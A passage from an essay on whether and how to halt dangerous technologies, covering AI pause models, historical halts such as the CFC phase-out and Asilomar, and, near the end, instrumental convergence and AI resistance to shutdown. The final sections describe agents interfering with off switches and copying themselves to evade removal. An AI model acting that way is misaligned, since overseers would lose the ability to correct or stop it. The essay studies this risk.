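Another weakness is that the argument measures outcomes by the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss this problem using the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, but it is plainly the right thing to do. Similarly, an early AI failure that kills 10,000 people improves the outcome only if it leads people to stop or take more care, because otherwise the larger failure still comes. They answer that their reasoning applies again to each new climb. That answer works only if safety measures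 are what keep AI climbing, but more chips and better algorithms also make it more powerful.

They also concede that some safeguards are less like chalk than like handles fixed to the rock, which the climber can grab as she falls, so that a fall from higher up may do less damage. Containment and kill switches seem to belong in this group, unless having them encourages people to build faster. A safeguard that makes a system look safe enough to expand can increase the eventual harm, so its effect on what developers do next matters as much as its effect on the system.

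### Economic growth against extinction

The worked example treats the benefits of a technology as a fixed sum. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, running advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk, δ, of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

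δ × *v* < 10%

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption per person. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual official methods and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so *v* is about 6.

If δ is 1%, the left side is 6% and society should run the AI. If δ is 2%, the left side is 12% and society should shut it down immediately. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and the range of expert opinion easily includes both.

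As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to extra consumption, so *v* rises until it is time to stop. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption grows. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. With δ at 1%, society should then run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

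In Jones's second model, the extinction risk comes all at once, when people adopt the AI. He calculated the largest risk worth taking, compared with a world where consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
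| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra purchases do. As people discount the future less, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI doesn't affect death rates, but rises above 90% in one of Jones's calculations if AI halves them, since future generations would benefit from longer lives too.

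Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and they would want lower cutoffs. He also leaves out the possibility of delaying AI until it is safer, which Houlden (2024) added in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error in the original results, and the corrected code showed that some pauses were worthwhile after all. Models like these can help people see which assumptions matter, but their exact results are unreliable.

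### The timing of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence if only people alive today count. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will eventually die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

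(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is an argument against a permanent ban, not a pause. To model a delay, Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. In this model, people should wait as long as another year of research saves more expected life than is lost to ordinary deaths. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, his formula implies launching once the risk falls to about 19%. That takes eight months from a starting risk of 20%, and more than nine years from 50%. These results depend heavily on how people value the future. For example, with a 50% risk and no safety progress, people should launch at once if they value all future years equally, but never launch if they discount the future by 3% a year.

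The formula also seems to exaggerate the harm of short delays. Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. But by his own count about 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The average is 40 years because most people are young and will die much later. With the lower rate, the launch threshold falls from 19% to 6 or 7%, and the best wait when the starting risk is 20% grows from eight months to roughly a decade.

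In Bostrom's more detailed model, the best time to pause is after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Researchers can then study the actual system, so he assumes that safety improves very quickly for a few months and then more slowly. The best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years, depending on the scenario. It is often best to speed up development to reach this stage sooner.

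This answers Collingridge directly, because it puts the pause where people would learn most. But it assumes they can still pause then. Somebody has to keep a finished and possibly uncontrollable system contained while researchers study it, and stop anyone from stealing or copying its weights. Rivals also have to stay behind. Bostrom himself says the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which is shorter than most of the pauses he recommends.

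Bostrom also modelled safety tests that a system is more likely to fail the more dangerous it is. In one scenario the tests lengthened the average wait before launch from 3.9 to about 5 years, and in another they shortened it from 6.3 to 4.2. People were better off on average in both cases, because bad results could delay the launch and good results could bring it forward. He says this works only if decision-makers are willing to let the results change their plans.

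Many people reject Bostrom's starting point. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent under present circumstances. Some online commenters objected that people care about their children's future and humanity's survival, not only about their own remaining years. One added that the same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in betting everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the approach all things considered, and that he was examining one part of a more complicated moral view. In 2003 he had reached nearly the opposite result by counting future generations, whose interests could justify even very long delays if these made extinction less likely.

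### The cost of a halt

The most serious harm from a halt would be lost lives. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, and advanced AI might eventually save many of them. This is a good reason to reject a careless or endless halt, but it doesn't rule out a useful one. Even if superintelligence ended all death on the day it launched, a one-year delay would save more of the people now alive than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. In practice the benefits would probably arrive more slowly. Bostrom notes that new treatments need long clinical trials, at least when they come from AI short of full AGI.

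A halt on frontier models would also not have to stop medical research with narrower systems. If such research produced effective treatments for ageing, the optimal pause in Bostrom's model would be longer, because fewer people would die while they waited. Switching off AI that people already rely on is different from pausing development, and real shutdowns have caused measurable harm.

The economic cost could be very large. If AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 10%, people would have less than half as much income after a ten-year halt as they would have had without it. Much of that income would be delayed rather than lost, but people who died in the meantime would never receive it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, the figure American policymakers use, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 a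 person. In most of the cases he modelled, it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even without counting future generations. Jones adds that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. These figures support large sacrifices, but they don't show that a halt is a better use of the money than safety research.

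Stopping would also harm some people more than others. Jones and Bostrom both conclude that poor people have more to gain from the gamble, and Bostrom adds people who are old or sick. That is a fair objection to letting comfortable people decide for everyone. But the people now deciding how fast to go are mostly AI developers, whose interests may differ even more from everyone else's. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks.

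Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance dangerously fast once it ended. The pause might also never end. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to go in later. Whoever is in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer more delay, even as the people who first agreed to the pause grow old. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but a single world authority would have no competitors. Setting an end date that could be extended only by a new decision would lower *s*, but it would also let a dangerous project restart by default.

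The objection about power is harder to quantify. Enforcing a halt requires the power to inspect data centres and punish those who break the rules. Bostrom warns that this could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that a government that stopped civilian work but exempted its armed forces would make AI-assisted coups more likely. If permanent tyranny counts as a catastrophe, this danger is part of *q*, the probability of catastrophe if work stops. A halt that cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points but created a 2% chance of permanent tyranny would then not reduce the overall probability of catastrophe.

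One reply to the worry that a halt would concentrate power is that continuing would too, because whoever first controls a superintelligence could have more power than any inspector. Bostrom thinks an international agreement with effective verification and no military exemption might avoid some of the danger of coups, though it would be more likely to become permanent. As a smaller step, he suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle. A leading developer could also pause alone, which would require no enforcement but would probably last only until a rival caught up.

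## Past attempts to stop, phase out or recall a technology

Models of when to stop a technology depend on a few probabilities, such as the chance that a pause ends on time or that a late shutdown works. The history of earlier attempts gives a rough idea of these probabilities, which can't be derived from theory.

Campaigners for limits on AI often appeal to this history. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, lists nuclear technologies, space weapons, the bioengineering of humans and eugenics among the things people have limited. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds new drugs, housing and hairdressing, which every American state licenses. These examples show that governments can obstruct a technology, but most involve licensing or delay rather than a complete halt, and the lists leave out attempts that failed.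 The results also look quite different depending on how far a technology had developed when people acted.

### Before it exists: mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution works in small steps and could never reverse all these molecules at once, but a laboratory might one day build such an organism.

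One reason to build a mirror bacterium was that it might mass-produce drugs made from mirror molecules, which can last longer in the body because enzymes do not easily break them down. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*), and Chinese and European funders supported related work.

In December 2024, 38 scientists advised against building mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 2024). Some of them had wanted to build the bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted the danger.

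1. A mirror bacterium could feed itself outside the laboratory. Some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on them. Engineers could also give it the ability to eat ordinary glucose.
2. Very little would kill it. The viruses that attack bacteria couldn't infect it, many microbes that eat bacteria probably couldn't digest it, and most natural antibiotics might not work on it.
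3. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so those of people, animals and plants might barely respond.
4. It could therefore spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of species, and nobody could remove it.

Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, accept that a mirror bacterium would probably grow slowly, since most of the available food would have the wrong handedness. But a population grows whenever births exceed deaths, and this one would have few causes of death. To illustrate a possible infection, they cite two inherited disorders that disable parts of the immune system. Each kills 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables. They admit the analogy is imperfect.

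Adamala and colleagues reject the compromise of building the organism but containing it, for example by making it depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature. The bacterium might evolve to overcome the safeguard, and anyone who had it could fairly easily engineer the safeguard away. Others could copy the method and leave the safeguard out. Secure laboratories also have accidents. Cooper and Sweere cite a count of roughly 70 human-caused exposures to high-risk pathogens worldwide between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidental. This record may be tolerable for ordinary pathogens, but a single escape of a mirror bacterium might be disastrous.

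Treatment wouldn't solve the problem either. A few existing antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria, but antibiotics normally rely on the patient's immune system to clear the remaining bacteria. Cooper and Sweere compare removal to getting ink out of water. Nobody could spray antibiotics over whole ecosystems, and releasing a mirror virus to kill the bacteria probably wouldn't eradicate them, because a specialised predator dies out as its prey becomes scarce.

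This case fits the four-premise argument for stopping unusually closely. People couldn't correct the organism after release, but they can still decline to make it, and Adamala and colleagues think they would lose little by declining because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. That last point is open to some doubt, because chemists can't yet make some of the most promising molecules at scale, according to *Mirror life* (2025), the Government Office for Science's notes of a British expert meeting.

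#### The dissent

Some biologists doubt that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Andrew Ellington, who engineers synthetic organisms at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and wouldn't survive well. A 2026 paper, *Synthetic Mirror Bacteria as a Frontier for Chiral Synthetic Biology and Biocontainment*, suggests that reversed chemistry could help with containment because mirror and natural organisms would struggle to use each other's molecules, though it says this wouldn't remove the risk. The British experts noted that the mismatch might also stop a mirror bacterium from invading cells, but that nobody knows whether this would outweigh its ability to evade the immune system. The technical report behind the warning is also tentative, and Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that "may"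 and "possible" appear in it hundreds of times.

The chemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror molecules, objects mainly to the timing of limits on research. Zhu (2025) wrote in *Nature* that his group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It had been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, and was still years from succeeding. Nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary living cell from its parts. Zhu compares limiting basic research now to banning alternating current long before anyone had electrified a city. He instead proposes a checkpoint when somebody builds an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts, which he says would still leave governments time to write rules against dangerous mirror cells.

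The two sides partly agree. Zhu also wants to prevent the creation of dangerous organisms, and Adamala and colleagues want research on mirror drugs to continue. Besides the organism itself, Adamala's group would forbid making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also suggest monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. The two sides disagree mainly about intermediate steps, especially making a mirror ribosome. Zhu says it would greatly speed up drug discovery. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted by Ireland, would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell.

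Zhu's checkpoint is reasonable only if the first mirror cell comes long after the first synthetic one. Progress on mirror parts in the meantime would shorten that gap, since a builder could then combine the parts using a known method of assembly. Researchers would also lose less knowledge from an early limit on mirror life than from one on most technologies, because they can test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, or how ordinary bacteria grow on mirror nutrients, without building the organism. Collingridge's dilemma, that people learn a technology's harms only by using it, therefore applies less strongly to mirror life than to AI, although the British experts thought many of the risks would stay unclear unless somebody made it.

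#### The position in 2026

Nobody has made a mirror organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), published by the research organisation RAND in November, says scientists might make one in 10 to 30 years. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be trying. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard and one of the 38, is more worried about the timing. He is quoted in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* as saying that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work.

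Restraint on mirror life has so far been mostly voluntary. Several American funders have said they won't fund work to create it. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but none was in force in February 2026. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for a global forum to set "red lines" well before a mirror organism becomes feasible. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) treats a mirror microbe as a hypothetical case and recommends better coordination and international dialogue, not a ban. Some scientists are still exploring the benefits. At a symposium of the Biophysical Society of Japan, described in *Mirror life at the crossroads*, one speaker presented estimates of what the applications might be worth.

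The scientists' restraint has held so far, but it hasn't been tested much. Nobody can build the technology yet, no company would lose an existing product by stopping, and no army is known to want it. Still, it shows that researchers will sometimes give up a funded goal because of an argument, without waiting for an accident.

### At the research stage: recombinant DNA

In 2025, researchers, funders and policymakers at a conference called the Spirit of Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. An article in Think Global Health argues that scientists' self-restraint won't be enough unless it turns into lasting policy. The best-known case where it did is the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, which gave the 2025 conference its name.

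In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had made the technique easy enough for many laboratories to use.

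In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. This was a pause in the strict sense, because the group also called for an international meeting to decide what to do next. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

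About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could restart if each experiment used containment that matched its estimated risk. Containment included sealed cabinets, filtered air and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. The pause had lasted seven months. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in June 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years. Bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978, and patients could buy it by 1982.

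In 2008 Berg wrote in *Nature* that nobody had documented a public health hazard from recombinant DNA technology. The precautions may have worked, or the danger may never have been serious, and we can't tell which from the record. Asilomar is evidence against the fear that temporary halts never end, because the pause led to a decision and the rules loosened as evidence came in. The NIH guidelines are still the main basis of American biosafety oversight, according to the National Academies.

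Conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The field was small and had no products yet, most of its leaders knew one another, and much of the money came from public agencies that could attach rules to grants. The scientists also believed that containment would work, whereas Adamala and colleagues believe it wouldn't, so they ask for something stricter than another Asilomar. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, although some participants came from the Soviet Union, which was then secretly setting up a programme to use the new genetics for weapons.

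### After wide use: ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were in refrigerators, spray cans and foam all over the world before anyone suspected they were harmful. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but world production soon recovered. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring.

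Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first the treaty only required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but governments tightened it repeatedly. Industrial countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Every UN member state has joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

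A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could therefore start by regulating a handful of factories rather than millions of refrigerator owners. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The company opposed regulation for years, then supported international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs.

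Few substitutes for CFCs were on the market when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, although people often credit the treaty's success to their availability. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when it no longer expected new rules, and resumed when rules looked likely again. The prospect of a ban gave companies a reason to develop the replacements that made the ban affordable. This worked because people wanted refrigeration and soft foam, and didn't care which gas was used.

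The Montreal Protocol gave countries reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which made staying out expensive. Developing countries got ten extra years to phase out CFCs and a fund to pay for new equipment.

Cheating was hard to hide because the gases end up in the air, where scientists can measure them. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

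Although the CFC phase-out was the most successful of any widely used technology, ending production did not remove the CFCs already in the atmosphere. The main ones last from about 50 to 100 years there, and nobody can collect them. A UN-backed scientific assessment published in 2023 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, nearly eighty years after the treaty was signed. Some of the substitutes are also powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

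### A ban without inspectors: the Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the treaty's official documents, but at about the same time it began a large expansion of its own germ weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

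Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that it employed more than 30,000 people. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to engineer strains that could resist antibiotics. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but outsiders couldn't prove it until the 1990s. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

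The treaty had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Equipment was little help as evidence, since the same fermenter can grow vaccine or anthrax. Alibek said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, but without inspections neither side could reassure the other.

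The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, as saying that the Biological Weapons Convention still provides no way to verify compliance, but that it has helped to prevent catastrophe for more than fifty years. Both claims may be true. The ban probably discouraged many states that didn't much want such weapons, but it failed to stop the state with the largest programme. Any halt that relies on promises could fail in the same way, whether it concerns germs or AI, which is why proposals for an AI halt give so much space to verification.

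### After it has spread: the polio vaccine virus

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus. Vaccinated children pass it on through their faeces, which can immunise their neighbours. But where few people are immune, the virus can circulate for months and mutate until it paralyses children as the wild virus does. The vaccine used to contain three types of poliovirus. Nobody had detected wild type 2 virus since 1999, but the type 2 part of the vaccine was causing about nine in ten of the paralysis cases in these outbreaks, so keeping it in use seemed to do more harm than good.

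In April and May 2016, 155 countries and territories switched within about two weeks to an oral polio vaccine without the type 2 virus. The switch was very successful as an administrative recall, and health workers around the world collected and destroyed old stock.

Type 2 virus was still circulating in places with poor surveillance, such as north-eastern Nigeria, and every child born after the switch lacked the gut immunity that the old vaccine had provided. Planners had meant to protect these children with an injected vaccine, but manufacturers couldn't make enough of it, and it prevents paralysis much better than it prevents spread. The most effective response available for outbreaks was an emergency vaccine that contained live type 2 virus. Health workers often used it too late or in too small an area, and it sometimes started new outbreaks.

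In 2024, a draft evaluation commissioned by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, which had led the switch, called the change "an unqualified failure". By then type 2 outbreaks had paralysed more than 3,300 children, and the programme had spent more than $1.8 billion fighting the outbreaks. A redesigned vaccine virus that is less likely to turn dangerous came into use in 2021. It has started fewer new outbreaks but hasn't ended them.

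Withdrawing the vaccine was much easier than eliminating the virus, and it removed protection against any virus that remained. Continuing with the old vaccine would also have paralysed some children, so the failure was less the decision to withdraw it than doing so before the remaining outbreaks were over and a good replacement was ready. Nobody could tell on the day of the switch when it would no longer be safe to reverse. Within a few years, so many people lacked immunity that it was risky either to leave type 2 out of the vaccine or to put it back.

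### Two computer worms

Conficker, a worm, was a program that copied itself from one computer to another without the owners' help. It appeared in November 2008 and used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. Many owners hadn't installed the fix, and within months the worm was on an estimated 9 to 15 million machines.

Each copy of the Conficker worm contacted a list of web addresses every day to look for new instructions. Early versions used a formula to generate 250 addresses a day. Security researchers worked out the formula, then worked with Microsoft and the bodies that run the internet's address system in the Conficker Working Group to register the addresses before the worm's creators could. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other domains. The group persuaded registries around the world to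 block those too, which largely kept the creators from using the network they had built.

But the worm stayed on the machines. Millions of owners had to act to remove it, but many didn't know they had it, and the group generally had no legal right to change other people's computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years later, and no visible effect from national clean-up campaigns.

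WannaCry spread in a similar way in May 2017, also through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. It encrypted files and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. On the first afternoon, a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it for about ten dollars. Each new copy of the worm checked that address first and shut itself down if the address responded, so registering it stopped most of the spread within hours.

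This was more luck than preparation. WannaCry's creators had probably added the check to make the program harder to study, and Hutchins didn't know what registering the address would do. Registering it didn't restore anyone's files. Copies on networks that couldn't reach the address kept spreading, and other criminals tried to knock the address offline, which would have restarted the worm. In August 2018 a variant halted production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

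Every copy of WannaCry depended on one address that an outsider could take over. Conficker's creators had removed any such single point of failure and kept adapting the worm when defenders caught up. An emergency stop works well if all copies must check in with something the defenders control. Even then, it only stops the copies from acting, and somebody still has to find and remove them.

### Invasive animals on islands

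Conservationists have long practice at removing things that multiply by themselves. People brought rats, cats and goats to islands, where the animals have wiped out many native species. Teams have spent about a century learning to remove them, mostly with poison, traps and guns. Spatz and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool*, counted 1,550 attempts on 998 islands and found that 88% succeeded.

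This rate is unusually high for reversing a biological invasion, and there is an accepted explanation. *Eradication or Control for Vertebrate Pests?* (Bomford and O'Brien, 1995) sets out the conditions for success. Hunters must remove animals faster than the population can replace them, even when few are left. New animals must be unable to arrive, and every animal that could breed must be at risk. Success also depends on detecting the last survivors and having enough money and public support to finish. An island surrounded by cold sea can meet all these conditions. On South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, helicopters spread poison over about 1,000 square kilometres between 2011 and 2015, and inspectors declared the island free of rats in 2018.

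The 88% success rate comes from islands where people had judged removal feasible, so it doesn't measure the odds for a typical invasion. Records of old failures may also be incomplete. Even if an attempt kills 99.9% of the animals, the survivors can repopulate the island. A large operation against mice on Gough Island in 2021 failed because some survived.

Efforts to remove invasive weeds in California were much more successful when the infestation was small (Rejmánek and Pitcairn, 2002). Teams usually succeeded when the plants covered less than a hectare, but only about a third of the time between 1 and 100 hectares, and about a quarter of the time between 100 and 1,000. A programme that waits until the problem is obvious may therefore be much less likely to succeed.

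### What the successes have in common

| Case | Who had to act | Could people see a failure? | Did it multiply by itself? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror life | A few specialised laboratories | Partly, from purchases and publications | It would if built | Nobody has built it |
| Recombinant DNA | A small research community | Mostly, from publications and colleagues | Possibly | Seven-month pause, then rules |
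| CFCs | A few producers, then all governments | Yes, in air samples | No | About 99% phased out |
| Soviet germ weapons | One secretive state | Hardly at all | Some of the germs could | Ban broken until the early 1990s |
| Type 2 polio vaccine | 155 countries and territories | Late, from sewage and paralysed children | Yes | More than 3,300 children paralysed |
| Conficker | Millions of computer owners | Yes, when machines called in | Yes | Nearly a million infected after six years |
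| WannaCry | One researcher, then computer owners | Yes | Yes | Most spread stopped in hours |
| Island invaders | One team per island | With difficulty | Yes | 88% of recorded attempts succeeded |

In the clearest successes, a small group could do what was needed, whether it was the leading geneticists in 1974, the makers of CFCs or the team on South Georgia. A small group isn't enough, since the Soviet leadership was one too and could have ended its programme at any time, but kept it going. The groups that succeeded also wanted the halt, or came to want it after the alternatives changed, and outsiders could usually notice if somebody cheated.

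Speed mattered most for things that copy themselves. The CFC phase-out still worked even though production continued for thirteen years after the first warning, but the delay made the recovery much longer. With a computer worm or a vaccine virus, a short delay can turn a small job into a permanent one. Invasive species on islands are an exception because the sea contains them, which gives people time to remove them.

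The cases also suggest that "stopped" is too vague a measure of success. The Conficker Working Group cut off the worm's instructions, but the worm remained on infected computers. The polio programme recalled a vaccine, but the virus continued to circulate. For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to count a closed service or an idle data centre as a reversal while copies of the weights remain elsewhere.

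### How far the cases apply to AI

It would be a mistake to average the results of these eight cases into a success rate for an AI halt. They aren't a fair sample, because people remember them for how they turned out. There may be many quiet halts that nobody wrote about, and many more that never got started. Hindsight also makes the outcomes look more predictable than they were. In 1987 few people expected the Montreal Protocol to become nearly universal, and in early 2016 the experts who planned the polio switch expected it to work.

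None of the successes required anyone to give up something as profitable as AI. DuPont had other products and expected to sell the replacements for CFCs, but the leading AI developers would give up the main thing they sell or hope to sell. Among these cases, the only large-scale cheating by a government was in the Soviet case, where the technology seemed to offer a military advantage. *Can a technology really be stopped?* uses nuclear energy as the classic regulated technology, but the nuclear evidence on this point is mixed. Private companies can't enrich uranium without government oversight, yet nine states have nuclear weapons, and none of the five recognised nuclear powers has given them up.

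Substitutes may also be harder to find for frontier AI than for refrigerants. People who bought refrigerators didn't care which gas was inside. Narrower AI systems could replace some uses of a frontier model, but a developer who wants a system that can do almost any intellectual task has no obvious safer alternative.

The largest difference is that nothing in these cases could plan against its own removal. Rats come closest among the animals. In an experiment in New Zealand, James Russell and colleagues released one radio-collared rat on a small rat-free island. It evaded traps, bait and dogs for 18 weeks, during which it swam 400 metres to another island, but it had no idea what its pursuers intended. The Conficker worm responded to its opponents' plans only because people rewrote it. An AI system that understood an attempt to switch it off could both copy itself like a worm and adapt like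 the people who wrote the worm. In that case, the success rates of past removals would overstate the chance of stopping it.

AI development is easier to halt in some ways than the spread of rats or the production of biological weapons. Rats need only food, and a biological weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory, but training a frontier model takes chips from a short supply chain, which is more like the CFC industry than the internet in 2008. Once copies of a model's weights have spread, however, recalling it starts to resemble the clean-up after Conficker.

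## Experiments on AI models facing shutdown

Researchers have used laboratory tests to study how hard an AI agent might be to stop. Some tested whether AI models allow a shutdown, and others tested whether a model could set up a working copy of itself on another machine, where people might not find it.

### Why an agent has a reason to keep running

The usual argument for why an AI system might resist shutdown is that staying on helps it achieve almost any goal, even if it has no fear of death. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with the goal of fetching coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, and the same is true of a machine with the goal of curing cancer. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same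 intermediate steps.

Suppose an agent values a finished task at 1 and an unfinished one at 0, and always finishes unless someone stops it. If it leaves the off switch alone, someone will stop it with probability *g*. If it interferes with the switch, the probability falls to *f*. Interfering therefore gains the agent *g* − *f*, whatever the task is. But the agent may also give some weight to obeying people, so that interfering costs it *c*. It then interferes only if

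*g* − *f* > *c*

The coffee argument shows that the left side is usually positive, but it doesn't give the size of *c*, which depends on the agent's training and instructions.

Much of the philosophical debate is about this last term. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably prevent its own shutdown, and an agent that prefers to be off will reliably cause it. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the switch, which amounts to setting *c* to zero. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when his owner asks. An agent could prefer to keep running and still stop on request.

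The same paper points out that the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe, not just agents with a general reason to keep running. It adds that a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have. This is a fair point about agents that care about people, but it is less reassuring if nobody can check whether an agent does.

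### Palisade's maths test

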